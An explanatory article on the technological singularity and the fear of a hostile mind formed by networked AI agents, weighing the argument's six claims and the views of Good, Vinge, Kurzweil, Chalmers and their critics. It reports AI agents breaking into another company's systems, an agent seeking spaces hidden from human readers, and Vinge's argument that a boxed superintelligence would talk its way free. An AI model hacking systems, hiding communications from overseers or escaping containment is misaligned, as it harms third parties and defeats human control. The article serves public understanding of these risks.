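# The technological singularity and the fear of a hostile mind formed by networked computers

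## The worry and the six claims it rests on

The technological singularity is a predicted time when greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Futurologists usually expect that intelligence to be an artificial intelligence (AI) that a laboratory builds on purpose. In another version, computers joined by the internet, or many AI programs exchanging messages, begin to act as a single mind with goals that harm people.

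The worry runs roughly as follows. Banks, hospitals, power companies and telephone systems all depend on connected computers. The programs on those computers become more capable every year, and some now hand work to one another with no person in between. One day the whole network might start to behave like a single creature, smarter than the people who built it and with aims they never gave it. Nobody could shut it down without also stopping the banks and hospitals, and it could then take over.

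Told like that, it is a single story, and people tend to believe or dismiss it whole. It is easier to examine as an argument with six claims:

1. Machine intelligence will come to exceed human intelligence, and quickly.
2. Connected computers can form one mind.
3. That mind would be more capable than its parts, and more capable than people.
4. It would have goals of its own that conflict with human welfare.
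5. Society depends on the network too heavily to switch it off.
6. It could therefore take power.

Claim 2 is that a "network mind" is possible. The term means a set of connected computers or AI programs that acts as one mind, or that people suppose acts as one. The argument does not require this mind to be conscious, because a network that competently pursued a harmful goal would be just as dangerous with no inner experience. Claim 4 does not require hatred either, since a network could conflict with human welfare without any ill will, for example by diverting a hospital's electricity to its own task.

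"Taking power" in claim 6 means a takeover, in which humanity loses the power to decide its own future to one or more AI systems. Experts more often discuss a slightly weaker possibility, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. A system could escape control in this sense without taking power. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities even for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It drew on evidence published before December 2025.

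### From language model to AI agent

The networks that worry people today consist largely of language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, one word or piece of a word at a time. It learns to do this from text rather than from rules written by a programmer. The developer feeds an enormous quantity of text to a neural network, which is a set of simple processing units arranged in connected layers. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths, called "weights", store what the model has learned.

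According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards it for desirable outputs, such as answers that people prefer or computer code that works. This matters for claim 4 because nobody writes a model's goals into its code, so a developer cannot look them up there. Researchers also still understand the inner workings of these models poorly.

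By itself, a model only produces text. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Developers make one by wrapping a model in extra software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a task in ordinary language and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file store and a calendar. The model produces text that names an action, such as a search for flights to Lisbon. The scaffolding performs the search and adds the results to the model's input, the model names its next action, and this repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. In the same way, the scaffolding can turn the model's text into purchases, emails and deleted files.

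A well-known example is OpenClaw, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that it can manage a calendar, shop online, read files and write emails. It runs on its owner's computer, so it can access the files there directly.

### Messages and copies

Agents communicate the same way they use tools. The text one agent produces becomes part of another agent's input. That text can be sent as a direct request, saved in a shared file or posted on a forum. Because the messages can be in plain English, agents from different companies can often understand one another with little preparation. Finding one another is harder, and engineers have written standards for that.

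One of them is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version appeared in March 2026. Each agent posts a "card" that lists its abilities and gives an address for requests. Another agent that needs one of those abilities can look up the card and send the work to that address. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, no human has to arrange the transfer. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organizations supported the standard after a year, but the Foundation is promoting its own project, and the figure doesn't show how many agents use the standard.

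*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how such a group might produce a financial report. Agent A receives the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C picks the revenue and net income out of the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A assembles the pieces into a summary. Together they can do financial analysis that no single member can do alone. The example is hypothetical rather than experimental, and the description would fit an ordinary accounts department equally well.

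Many agents in a group may run the same model. A trained model is a very large file of weights, which its owner can load onto thousands of machines at once. Each running copy is called an "instance". Instances share the model's knowledge, habits and weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. They do not automatically share a memory, because each works from its own input, which consists of the task it received, the results of its own actions and the messages that have reached it. An instance has no access to another's work until a person or program passes it along.

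So a thousand instances of one model are not one mind merely because they are copies, though they may find it unusually easy to work together. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of a single model should have fewer conflicting aims than the staff of a human organization, and that they can exchange information far faster. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) calls another instance of the same model a clone "for all intents and purposes". That is about right if one thinks of identical twins, who start out alike and then have different lives. Bariach and Law also expect agents to meet many others that different companies built to serve other interests.

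### Why an idea from the 1990s came back

The idea that a network might "wake up" is more than thirty years old. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed it among four routes to superhuman intelligence and counted the network's human users as part of what would wake up. He had little choice, because the computers of 1993 could supply speed and storage but their users did most of the thinking. By 2026, programs on the network could plan, act and write to one another, so the idea no longer depended on including people.

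Two events put the worry in the news. In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Some posts were about overthrowing humans, others set out a religion, and one agent asked for private spaces where neither the server nor any human could read what agents wrote. Elon Musk called it "just the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that he was not sure a coordinated "skynet" was coming (Skynet is the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films), but he was certain about "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

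Moltbook is poor evidence for a network mind, for reasons reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). The site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in its database. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site's total included those accounts, a single agent had registered more than half of them. Nagli also found that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. As for the talk of rebellion, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School noted that the models had learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on such a forum will write something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés.

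The second event is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and divided the work among themselves. Newspapers adopted the word "swarm", which CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, defines as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose organization campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, made claim 2 in a mainstream outlet when he compared a swarm to a colony of bees, which "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, interprets the same events differently. Morris suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms, and considers this a threat too. A tribe has many minds, so on this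 view the agents could be dangerous even if claim 2 is false.

### How the claims come apart

A singularity does not require a network mind. If a program in one laboratory designed a better program, which designed a better one still, and so on, claim 1 would be true even if the laboratory had no outside connection, and claim 2 would be irrelevant. (The program would run on many chips wired together, but people ordinarily count that as one machine.) Vinge also allowed for a route through biology, in which medicine improves the human intellect and no artificial mind appears.

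A network mind could be harmless. CBS News gives the example of a hospital that uses a swarm of agents to retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. Suppose those agents worked together so closely that the staff could best predict them by treating them as one agent trying to find every patient a bed. That would be a network mind on any definition based on behavior, and its goal would be the hospital's own. Real agents can also coordinate for no purpose. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes a test in which a thousand agents chose between two meaningless options and drifted into agreement, with no reward for agreeing. Such agreement is far from a mind, but it shows that coordination among agents is not in itself a sign of a plot.

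A network can also do great harm without being a mind. Nagli found that an outsider could pose as any agent on Moltbook, rewrite any post and read private messages. Many of the agents reading those posts had access to their owners' files and accounts, so a forged post might have given an intruder access to a great many computers. The damage would have come from a person exploiting careless security.

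Harm can also come from how agents interact, without any intruder. Bariach and Law tell a story about the captains of a hundred fishing boats who hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time. Nobody planned for the warnings to stop working, and the fleet has no mind that could plan it. Bariach and Law fear the same among AI agents, where the well-behaved ones may lose out to the rest.

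Some of the claims support each other. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence, which they define as the ability to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. If they are right, machines could first match people by working as a network, and claim 1 would be true because claim 3 is. They say their proposals concern a larger, future network, not the present one. Claim 5 doesn't depend on AI, because a society could be unable to switch off its computers even if none of the programs on them were intelligent.

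Claim 6 is the conclusion, but its "therefore" skips the step from capability to power. That step needs its own argument, because a network could be clever, at odds with people and too useful to switch off, and still lack the means to govern anybody.

The probability of the whole chain can be estimated by judging how likely each claim is if all the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the answers. If each of the six claims gets 80 percent, the result is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. At 95 percent each it is about 74 percent, and at 50 percent it is less than 2 percent. These figures only illustrate how quickly doubts compound. The method tends to favor sceptics, because people who score the claims one by one easily forget to assume the earlier ones are true and so rate each claim too low. The product also covers only this one route to danger. If claim 2 is false, a single machine might still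 attempt a takeover by itself.

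## What futurologists mean by the singularity

The word "singularity" is older than the claim that machine intelligence will quickly exceed human intelligence. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute to the mathematician and computer pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before.

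The passage gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines. It attributes the singularity to technology in general and to changes in how people live. Just before it, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so von Neumann may have expected scientific curiosity to end too. The word "singularity" may be Ulam's own, because he put the worry about science in quotation marks but only paraphrased the remark about the singularity.

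In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. Near an "essential" singularity, which is a worse case, a function of complex numbers takes practically every value and approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam didn't indicate whether he meant the phrase that strictly. He called most of his friend von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading up to the Second World War "amazingly correct", but von Neumann also thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after the war, and none came.

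### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician Irving John Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a human baby's for many times the money. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

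*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which appeared a few years later and which other writers usually date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop, in which each generation of machines arrives faster than the last, an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

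He added that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web page of extracts, leaves out that condition. The page also includes Good's prediction about the machine's design. He expected it to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once, even if its components ran a million times faster than the brain's. The huge banks of chips on which developers now train their models fit that description.

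### Vinge's four routes

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, prepared the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He quoted Ulam and Good, but objected that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered a greater-than-human mind essential to the singularity. Without one, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Researchers now usually call such a mind a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest.

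Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore committed himself to dates, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. It could reach the goal by three of his four routes:

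1. People build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The connection between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route does not rely on people. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably easier than AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. His evidence for the network route was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose "group mind" gave support staff an advantage. System administrators did the thinking in that group mind by answering each other's questions, and Vinge believed the computer systems of 1993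 would have collapsed under their own complexity without it. He also counted "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)" among the components of the future Internet.

Vinge thought the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He left that forecast out of the version he revised for the *Whole Earth Review* later the same year, though he still thought people vastly underestimated the Internet.

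Vinge's essay offers little support for the idea of a mind made only of networked machines. The closest passage is a remark that, with enough networked devices in the world, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Vinge was describing how the singularity might look when it came, and a single runaway AI with access to those devices could give the same impression.

### Why Vinge expected harm

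Most of Vinge's reasons for pessimism concern a mind that people build but are not part of. He wrote that such a mind would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine intelligence locked up. If a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the guards, a guard who takes one minute to answer a question gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next one. Given enough time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. This was his mild case, a human-like mind that only thinks faster. He expected a truly superhuman mind to be much stranger, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at one human insight.

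He thought that building rules into the machine would not work either. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competing people would choose the more capable and more dangerous kind. He expected the same competition to defeat any legal ban. He considered human extinction a possible result, though perhaps not the most frightening one. He also imagined minds equal to a human's serving as components in larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing.

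Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. He thought amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", since people evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He wrote that even the egalitarian version, in which the Internet woke up along with all of humanity, could look like a nightmare. His only support for this was a reference to Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, and he cut the sentence from the revised version. He may have had in mind a question he raises later, about what happens when pieces of a self can merge or make copies. If so, the danger in his network route is that people would lose their separate selves in the network, which is very different from claim 4, where the network has goals that conflict with theirs.

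### Kurzweil's curves

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil's method is to extend trends. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives some of the usual examples: Internet speed, gene sequencing, the sharpness of brain scans and Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Anything that doubles every two years grows roughly thirtyfold in a decade and a millionfold in forty years. If the doubling continues, the next forty years will bring far more change than the last forty, but most of the argument depends on that assumption.

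Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, cites a *TIME* interview in which Kurzweil described the singularity as a merger, with humans joining with AI through brain-computer interfaces and becoming "much smarter". This is close to Vinge's third route, but in Good's version the machines leave human intelligence far behind.

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" had several meanings, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had long argued for one of them. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

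Kurzweil's school, called accelerating change, holds that new technology helps people develop more technology, so the pace of change keeps rising. In the strong form of this view, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions will arrive.

Vinge's version of the singularity is the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Vinge argues that once minds smarter than human ones are shaping the future, people can no longer see what is coming. A stronger version of this view holds that they cannot predict anything at all.

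Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. A mind that can improve minds can improve itself, and so become better at making further improvements. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like the splitting atoms in a nuclear chain reaction. The explosion continues only if that average stays above one.

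Yudkowsky thought the modest claims supported each other but the strong ones conflicted. Extending Moore's law to 2099, for example, means predicting what lies beyond the event horizon. It also means assuming that progress will keep its old pace even after minds much faster than human ones take over the research, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

An imagined future shows the difference. Suppose the costs of computing, gene sequencing and clean energy each halve every two years until 2100. Human engineers design every improvement, using software that helps them but never outdoes them. In 2040 a publisher brings out an almanac that correctly predicts the next thirty years of inventions to within a year or two. People in that world would live through accelerating change. They would not have reached an event horizon, because inventions would still be predictable,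 and no machine would have set off an intelligence explosion. They would also have no superhuman network to fear. Evidence that technology is speeding up is therefore not by itself evidence for claim 1.

The strong form of the event horizon causes a different problem for the worry, because if nobody could predict anything about a superhuman mind, nobody would have grounds to fear it or to feel safe from it. Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to show that some predictions would still be possible. To predict its exact moves, you would have to play as well as it did, but a spectator who couldn't guess a single move could still predict that it would beat an amateur. Claims 4 to 6 are forecasts of this looser kind, about what a superhuman network would want and whether it would win.

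### What became of the dates

Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but because he gave only a probability, this does not prove his reasoning wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose hardware estimate Vinge borrowed, predicted that computers would have the power needed for human-level AI before 2010. In 1998 he expected human-level AI itself by 2040.

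Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, and whether his prediction failed depends on which version of it one reads. In the body of the essay, he wrote that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "will occur during the next thirty years". That did not happen, since no machine in 2023 was a superintelligence. In the abstract, he predicted only that people would have "the technological means" to create one. A defender could argue that the chips and basic methods existed by 2023 and that developers had not yet used them to build one. Nobody can check that until somebody builds a superintelligence and learns what it required.

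Vinge's wider window runs to 2030 and has not yet closed. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and nothing would ever wake up. Computing power kept growing, which is modest evidence in his favor. Telling the Future, a forecasting newsletter that returned to Vinge's prediction after the AI incidents of 2026, notes that his earlier deadline passed only a few years ago. Its author does not claim to know whether a singularity is approaching, and worries more about the next few years.

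Kurzweil's dates have not yet arrived, but one from a more recent forecast has. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI systems could produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots could do everyday physical tasks by 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds, Altman's first prediction came true on time.

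### How people use the word in 2026

In 2026 several people who run AI companies, or sell services to them, announced that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk did so on X in January. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that it had begun on January 1, according to the Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was a little more careful, saying in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. In the same Romanian report, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed such talk as speculation and invention.

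Altman made the best-known announcement that the singularity has arrived. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI can now improve itself, which would be the start of an intelligence explosion. But according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman also described a steady exponential curve with no single tipping point, which sounds like accelerating change. His June 2025 essay had already mixed the meanings by declaring humanity "past the event horizon" and then giving a schedule for 2026 and 2027.

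Stripe's founders conceded that the term "singularity" was vague and possibly overused. They used it anyway because of a shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the number of new firms. That is accelerating change at most, since a boom in new companies can happen without any machine being smarter than the people who start them.

Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, came closer to Good's view. Introducing the text of a lecture he had given at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that people were evidently "in the early stages of the singularity". He described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and the improved technology supports better AI. Human scientists remain in this loop, each supervising hundreds or thousands of artificial experts.

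Clark also presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. That is roughly 9 percent growth a year, which would be astonishing for a rich country. But economists can still model such growth, so it falls short of Vinge's singularity, which was supposed to be the point where their models stop working.

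By November, business magazines were using the looser sense too. In the *Fortune* article *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. Many people also felt unable to keep up with the changes earlier technologies brought.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects all of these announcements. He complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term, and he tries out several definitions himself. He argues that the singularity Kurzweil described has not happened because humans have not merged with AI. He also says that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are hiring again, and that people can still switch the systems off. He adds that a human at OpenAI launched the operation that ended in the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had left out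 its usual safeguards.

Good's definition supports Marcus, because it requires a machine to far surpass people at all intellectual activities, and even a correct proof of a famous theorem would cover only one of them. His point about the attack is weaker, because showing that a person started it does not show that anyone controlled it afterwards.

### The charge of religion

Singularitarianism is the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should work to make it a good one. Critics have long compared it to a religion. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* begins with the interviewer's surprise that clever people believe preposterous things. The examples are the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky.

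The comparison with religion is not hard to support. Vinge wrote that immortality would be achievable in the best case. He pictured a universe "filled with benevolent gods", admitted that he might wish to become one of them, and closed with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson that defines God as mind grown beyond human comprehension. Altman said he had been waiting for the singularity his whole life. Predicted dates for the singularity have also been revised more than once, as have those for the Second Coming.

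Yudkowsky dismisses the charge as a fourth meaning of the word, invented by people who read a blog post about a newspaper article and conclude that "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen". He says the three real schools have premises and conclusions that a critic can dispute one at a time.

The comparison with religion does not refute Good or Vinge. Good's conclusion follows from a definition and a premise about machine design, which anyone can dispute. Vinge, unlike most prophets, gave dates and described what the world would look like if he was wrong. The resemblance between their hopes and religious ones helps explain why the idea appeals to people, but it is not evidence about whether the idea is true.

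The reply is a weaker defense of believers who postpone the date each time it passes without losing confidence. It is also a weak defense of executives who announce that the singularity has arrived without defining it, because no critic could say what would prove them wrong.

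## Whether machine intelligence could improve itself without limit

The argument for Good's intelligence explosion has three premises, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out using three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which Chalmers placed at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His argument runs:

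1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are more cautious estimates than those of Good, Vinge or Kurzweil. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to build another one, such as a war, a legal ban or lack of interest.

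### The premises and who rejects them

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose reject this premise because they hold that no computer can emulate human thinking. Chalmers answers that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers could use it too. John Searle objects that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behavior, which is all the first premise requires.

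The second premise holds if people build AI by a method they can easily improve. Machine learning, the method behind today's language models, qualifies because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction does not qualify, because although parents already produce human-level intelligence, they cannot get a genius by going about it better. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of an average brain is still an average brain. To reject this premise, a critic has to believe that human intelligence happens to be the highest level people can build, a view few defend.

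Most of the critics below reject the third premise. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would improve forever, but the gains would total only about 21 percent.

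### A simple model of the feedback

One equation covers a range of possibilities between fading progress and an explosion:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the intelligence of the best machine, on a scale where the first machine scores 1, and t is time in years. The left side, dI/dt, is the speed at which I is rising. The constant k covers everything that does not depend on the machine, such as the number of human researchers. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback. If I goes up by 1 percent, the speed of improvement goes up by about p percent.

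Suppose k is 0.5 a year. Every machine then starts by improving at half a unit a year, whatever the value of p.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With p = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/4)². Growth never stops, but the percentage gain shrinks every year. With p = 1, it is I = e^(t/2), which is exponential growth, like compound interest. With p = 1.5, it is I = 1/(1 − t/4)², and the denominator reaches zero at year four.

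After one year the three scores are still close together. Nobody can measure machine intelligence precisely enough to tell 1.65 from 1.78, so a single year of data is a poor guide to which curve progress is following.

Chalmers's conclusion does not require p to be above 1. If k holds steady and nothing else interferes, a hundredfold rise takes 3.6 years with p = 1.5, about nine years with p = 1 and 36 years with p = 0.5. All three times are within decades. His example of shrinking gains limits growth much more than p = 0.5 does, because the total gain never exceeds 21 percent.

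In AI research, p combines several things that are hard to measure separately. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Their counterpart of p is the sum of two numbers. The first measures how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones when the research staff stays the same, and it is below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find. The second measures the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms.

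If the sum is above 1, progress speeds up even with no extra staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration". For example, if the first number is 0.4, a loop value of 0.5 gives a total of 0.9 and progress gradually slows, while a loop value of 0.7 gives 1.1 and progress accelerates.

No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, because energy and the laws of physics set limits. In an early calculation by Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year because faster machines are doing the research, then after six months, three months and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely often. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states more generally that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of self-improvement rapidly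 approaches zero. Even if developers could train a leading model in a day instead of weeks or months, only 1,461 generations would fit into four years. An infinite result is a sign that the equation stopped describing real machines at some earlier date.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the third premise rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. He criticizes Nick Bostrom's 2014 defense, which uses "recalcitrance" to mean how hard a system is to improve. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could fall rapidly as AI becomes more powerful, and appeals to Moore's law and past advances in software. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising. He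 has a point about the evidence, since doubling the components on a chip does not double a machine's intelligence.

Evidence from other industries also supports him. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms find a similar pattern when they leave out AI's own help with the research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion.

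The usual reply is that none of those industries produced its own researchers, whereas a better AI model can help develop its successor. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as in the example above where 0.4 and 0.7 add up to 1.1. This means diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, but it does not answer Thorstad's complaint about evidence, because someone still has to show that this feedback loop is strong enough.

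Chalmers argues that a small difference in intelligence can make a large difference in what someone designs. His example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than the average person but helped to design the computer. The argument is weak because Turing also had training, colleagues and an unusual set of interests, and nobody knows how much of his achievement was due to intelligence.

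Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder, an effect he called the "complexity brake." *Lossy self-improvement*, which revives his argument, predicts that AI models will become central to developing new models but that friction will prevent runaway improvement. It expects more computing power and more agents to bring more waste and repetition. Allen's brake applies to understanding, though, and developers have built much better models while understanding them poorly. If they can continue to do so, the brake may not slow them for some time.

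### S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, has long argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of one for an endless exponential. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food. The standard equation for S-curve growth is dI/dt = k·I·(1 − I/M), where M is the ceiling. The last factor is close to 1 at the start and shrinks to zero as I approaches M.

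With k = 0.5 again and a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve reaches 7.34 after four years and the exponential reaches 7.39. After fourteen years, the S-curve reaches about 520 and the exponential about 1,100. Modis is therefore right that long exponential growth does not prove there is no ceiling. But the same data give almost no information about where the ceiling is, and a ceiling a thousand times above human level would not be reassuring. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest intelligence possible.

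Technologies also replace one another, so one S-curve can start where another flattens. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts diminishing returns within the current way of building AI, but says capable systems might find a new one. It predicts something like this in the coming decade, at first with human researchers and AI agents working together.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a small-scale version of the S-curve, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost one unit each, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by about half, from 2 units to 1.01. Nearly all the remaining cost lies in the process that AI cannot improve.

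### Chips and experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which means training models and waiting for the results. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week will take that long no matter how fast the researcher who designed it can think.

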